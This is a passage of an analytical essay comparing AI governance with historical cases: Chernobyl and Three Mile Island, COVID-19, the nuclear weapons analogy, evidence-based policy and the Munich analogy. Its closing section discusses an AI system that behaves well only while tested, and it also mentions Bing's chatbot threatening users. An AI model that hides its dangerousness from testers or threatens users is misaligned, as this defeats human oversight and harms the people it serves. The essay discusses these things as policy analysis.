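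Two nuclear accidents are a closer comparison. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States tightened its nuclear regulations, and American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments studied the accident but signed no treaty.

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had acknowledged the accident. Within five months, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on helping countries that have them. The radiation had crossed borders, its source was obvious, and no existing treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.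 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had members from both sides of the Cold War and could draft a treaty quickly. Operators around the world later copied the inspection institute created in the United States after Three Mile Island.

The 1986 conventions asked governments only to share information and help one another. A binding convention on reactor safety followed in 1994. The 2011 Fukushima disaster received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. This history suggests that after a bad AI accident that crossed borders, governments would fairly quickly agree to report accidents. The United States and China had begun to discuss such reporting by September 2026. The nuclear cases give much less reason to expect governments to agree on limits to what companies may build.

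### Relying on wake-up calls

Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that many people who work on AI policy are counting on a shock they have not thought through. He gives three ways it could disappoint them.

The shock that would make governments act may not come in time. If AI safeguards stop most amateurs, the first group to get past them may be determined and well funded, and the first visible harm could be enormous. Near misses seldom make national headlines. Job losses may come as slightly fewer vacancies each year, with no single month bad enough to make news.

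People may also fail to see that AI was involved. A cyberattack planned with AI can look like the work of skilled hackers, and investigators may take years to trace a pathogen's origin. By then the policy window has closed, and governments have tightened the rules on computer security or laboratories but not on AI.

The shock may also raise the wrong issue. A faked video that causes a market panic would bring in different experts and laws from those that matter for loss of control. Leicht suspects that the first shock has the largest effect, because politicians then take positions and later shocks change fewer minds. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built on its German border, which the German army went round in 1940.

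The events of 2026 only partly support him. The Hugging Face intrusion did limited damage but made headlines around the world, so a near miss can act as a shock. But ministers began citing the attack on Britain's welfare department before investigators had identified the attacker, and the bill the government promised was about reporting cyberattacks. In 1976, an outbreak of a different disease saved the swine flu programme. A shock tends to help whichever proposal is ready, even if that proposal has little to do with what caused the shock.

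Leicht advises getting better at tracing harm to AI quickly and forming alliances with groups, such as unions, that a different kind of shock would make prominent. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis. These proposals are compatible, and most would be useful even if no warning shot came.

### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

Many AI researchers hope that AI will advance gradually, because governments would then have time to adapt. Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, questioned this early in the pandemic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year,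 so even a slow takeoff would be several times faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

Her argument runs like this:

1. Gradual progress is safer only if governments learn from weaker systems, respond to warning signs, and agree in time that there is a problem.
2. COVID-19 gave them a chance to do all of this. They had dealt with SARS, and Western countries had at least a month's warning from China.
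3. Most of them did not use the chance. As late as March 2020, people were still comparing the virus to ordinary flu.
4. Unless institutions improve, gradual progress in AI may therefore not be much safer than a sudden jump.

Other researchers objected in the comments that governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a problem that develops over years. They also argued that engineers can look for the causes of dangerous behaviour in weak AI systems and fix them before building stronger ones, whereas in early 2020 governments could only limit the damage. The virus also appeared suddenly, while AI that was transforming the economy would be obvious to everyone. Krakovna replied that people are bad at reacting to exponential growth, and that someone with a harmless robot at home might take it as proof that fears about more powerful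 AI were overblown.

The third premise is too sweeping. Taiwan and South Korea did learn from earlier coronaviruses, and Krakovna herself later noted that governments responded faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original virus. Officials seem to apply lessons from a past danger when the new one closely resembles it. Nobody knows whether the failures of today's AI systems will resemble those of later ones closely enough for this to help.

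The reply about time is also weaker than it sounds. Governments have had decades to deal with carbon dioxide, and Britain had more than five years to prepare for war with Germany. In both cases officials spent part of that time waiting. COVID-19 is good evidence that a government can fail to act on a clear warning, but poor evidence of how likely that failure is when the danger grows over years.

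### Nuclear weapons as a model

The nuclear comparison is common enough to have its own literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language studies, selected from searches of academic databases and the web, that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear history. The studies fall into four groups, which cover the early development of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

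Critics say AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare usefully. AI is software with many uses, private companies lead its development, and no event has united opinion about its dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Hatz accepts these differences but finds the comparison useful in ways that don't depend on close similarity.

The nuclear comparison supplies concepts for thinking about AI. Some strategists have adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its computers. The comparison also shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve America's lead. Finally, the comparison makes bold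 proposals respectable, since serious people in the 1940s discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work.

A popular proposal is to control AI chips as governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But they are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it without the many chips needed to train it.

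Hatz's count shows how researchers use the analogy, but not whether their lessons are correct. She left out studies that discuss the analogy but recommend no policy, so the 43 probably lean towards people who find it helpful. She also argues that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but if both similarities and differences count in the analogy's favour, almost nothing can count against it. Nuclear history is a good source of questions to ask about a proposal, but a government can't use it to determine which proposal will work.

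### Acting before there is proof

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers argued that year that if a policy would commit a government heavily, the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that this standard can defeat its own purpose:

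1. The available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a new kind of disaster leaves no data beforehand. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
2. Some rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Others govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet.
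3. Not knowing enough can be a good reason to delay the first kind. It is a reason to adopt the second kind now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

They list 15 such measures, including registration of large models, external risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place. Britain and the United States each had one, a national AI institute.

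They also quote tobacco and fossil fuel advocates whose demands for more evidence closely resemble recent statements on AI. The resemblance is a reason to examine the motives of people who make such demands, but asking for more evidence can be right in one case and wrong in another. By 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer. Russell Alexander, however, was right to ask in 1976 what evidence would justify storing the swine flu vaccine instead of injecting it.

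The usual reply is that early rules can be wrong and are hard to undo. A law that applies only above a set amount of computing power may miss a small, efficient model, and agencies tend to remain after the alarm that led to their creation has passed. Casper and colleagues answer that a reporting rule can at worst cause unnecessary paperwork, and that stricter rules would follow only if people found the information persuasive. This somewhat understates the risks, since paperwork is a greater burden on small companies, and officials may come to treat a completed form as proof of safety.

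Early AI rules have not been hard to undo so far, though. Biden's order on reporting safety tests lasted less than 15 months, and the European Union postponed parts of its AI Act before they applied. The ozone treaty's regular scientific reviews were a good way to deal with mistakes. On this evidence, reporting rules with a fixed review date are worth having before anyone can prove serious harm. The argument doesn't support a ban on training large models, and Casper and colleagues don't claim it does.

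### The lessons of Munich

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that historical analogies shape leaders' decisions, although politicians also often cite history to defend decisions they have already made. Leaders can use an analogy to judge what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and what to do about it. Khong finds that three analogies can account for America's choices in Vietnam: the Korean War, Munich and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. He draws on psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies badly.

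The Munich analogy has lasted the longest. These are some of the occasions when people arguing for force compared an opponent to the dictators of the 1930s, or a compromise to appeasement.

| Occasion | Who made the comparison | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korea, 1950 | President Truman | South Korea survived, after three years of war |
| Suez, 1956 | Anthony Eden, the British prime minister | Britain and France invaded Egypt and had to withdraw within two months |
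| Cuba, 1962 | General Curtis LeMay, who wanted air strikes | President Kennedy chose a blockade, and the Soviet missiles left |
| Vietnam, 1965 | President Johnson | The United States lost |
| Kuwait, 1990 | President George H. W. Bush | A coalition drove out the Iraqi army |
| Iraq, 2003 | President George W. Bush | The invaders found none of the weapons they had cited |

The comparison to Hitler preceded both successes and disasters, so its use is very weak evidence about whether an opponent resembles him. It also reduces the 1930s to the lesson that aggressors should be confronted early. The British record gives equal support to arming early and deciding later when to fight.

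An analogy for AI can suggest a policy before anyone has described what AI does. Calling AI the new atomic bomb, for example, suggests a secret government project or an arms control treaty. Richard Neustadt, who co-wrote the swine flu study, and the historian Ernest May later advised officials to write down the similarities and differences before relying on a comparison.

### Where AI matches the cases and where it differs

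AI is developing faster than most laws can be passed, but more slowly than an epidemic spreads. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on the largest models began more than four years later. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it grows nearly 800-fold in four years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and task length doesn't measure danger directly. Detailed laws will probably still lag behind, and governments will probably rely on executive orders and voluntary deals. It is much less certain that they will act too late, since ministers closed whole countries within weeks in 2020 once they expected hospitals to be overwhelmed.

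Private companies are building AI, whereas governments owned the atomic bomb from the start, so the makers of CFCs are a closer comparison for AI companies. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came to support limits that would also bind its competitors. This suggests that leading AI companies would do the same, and in 2026 some did. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, while AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so their support will probably weaken when a rule threatens their main product. This prediction deserves only moderate confidence because it is based mostly on one industry.

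**Large expected benefits.** AI resembles fossil fuels in that people expect to gain a lot from it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by only about 0.5 per cent over ten years, but investors and governments are counting on far more. People already depended on coal and oil when the warnings about carbon dioxide came, whereas many of the benefits expected from AI have not yet arrived. In principle that makes early limits easier, since fewer voters would lose something they already have, but the advantage shrinks as more people rely on AI at work. The safest of these predictions is probably that governments will pay for research and ask for reports long before they limit the technology itself, as the climate record and the AI record since 2023 both suggest.

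Einstein's letter warned Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the United States eventually responded by building one. Alarm about AI can likewise speed up its development if leaders mainly fear that another country will get there first. They may also misjudge how close that country is, as the Americans did with Germany. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which competition is especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched, and in which safety work can increase the risk by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner.

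In 1941 Americans feared what Germany would do with a bomb, and having their own seemed to offer some protection. But if a country can lose control of its own AI, winning the race doesn't protect it, and both sides have a reason to slow down. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. This suggests that rivals will exchange information about accidents fairly early but accept real limits only once both believe they are in danger themselves. This is only a plausible guess, because it rests on one wartime race and one Cold War.

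An AI system may itself act, and none of the historical cases matches this well. A virus evolves but doesn't plan, and CFCs do neither. Hitler planned, and he misled Chamberlain about his intentions, but people could at least read *Mein Kampf* and count his aircraft. If an AI system behaved well only while someone was testing it, periods without visible problems would be less reassuring.

In the swine flu example, a quiet summer lowered the risk of a pandemic from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, assuming that a dangerous virus had a 90 per cent chance of turning up somewhere. If tests had only a 30 per cent chance of revealing a dangerous AI system, a clean result would lower a 10 per cent risk to about 7 per cent.

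Taken too far, this reasoning makes the fear impossible to refute, because every clean test can be read as a successful deception. Evidence could not lower the "unknown" probability of a pandemic in 1976 either. Officials could avoid repeating this problem by asking how often a test detects a system that engineers have deliberately made dangerous. These cases do not support a confident prediction of how governments would treat an AI system that hides how dangerous it is, but Chamberlain's trust in Hitler suggests that some leaders would believe what it told them.
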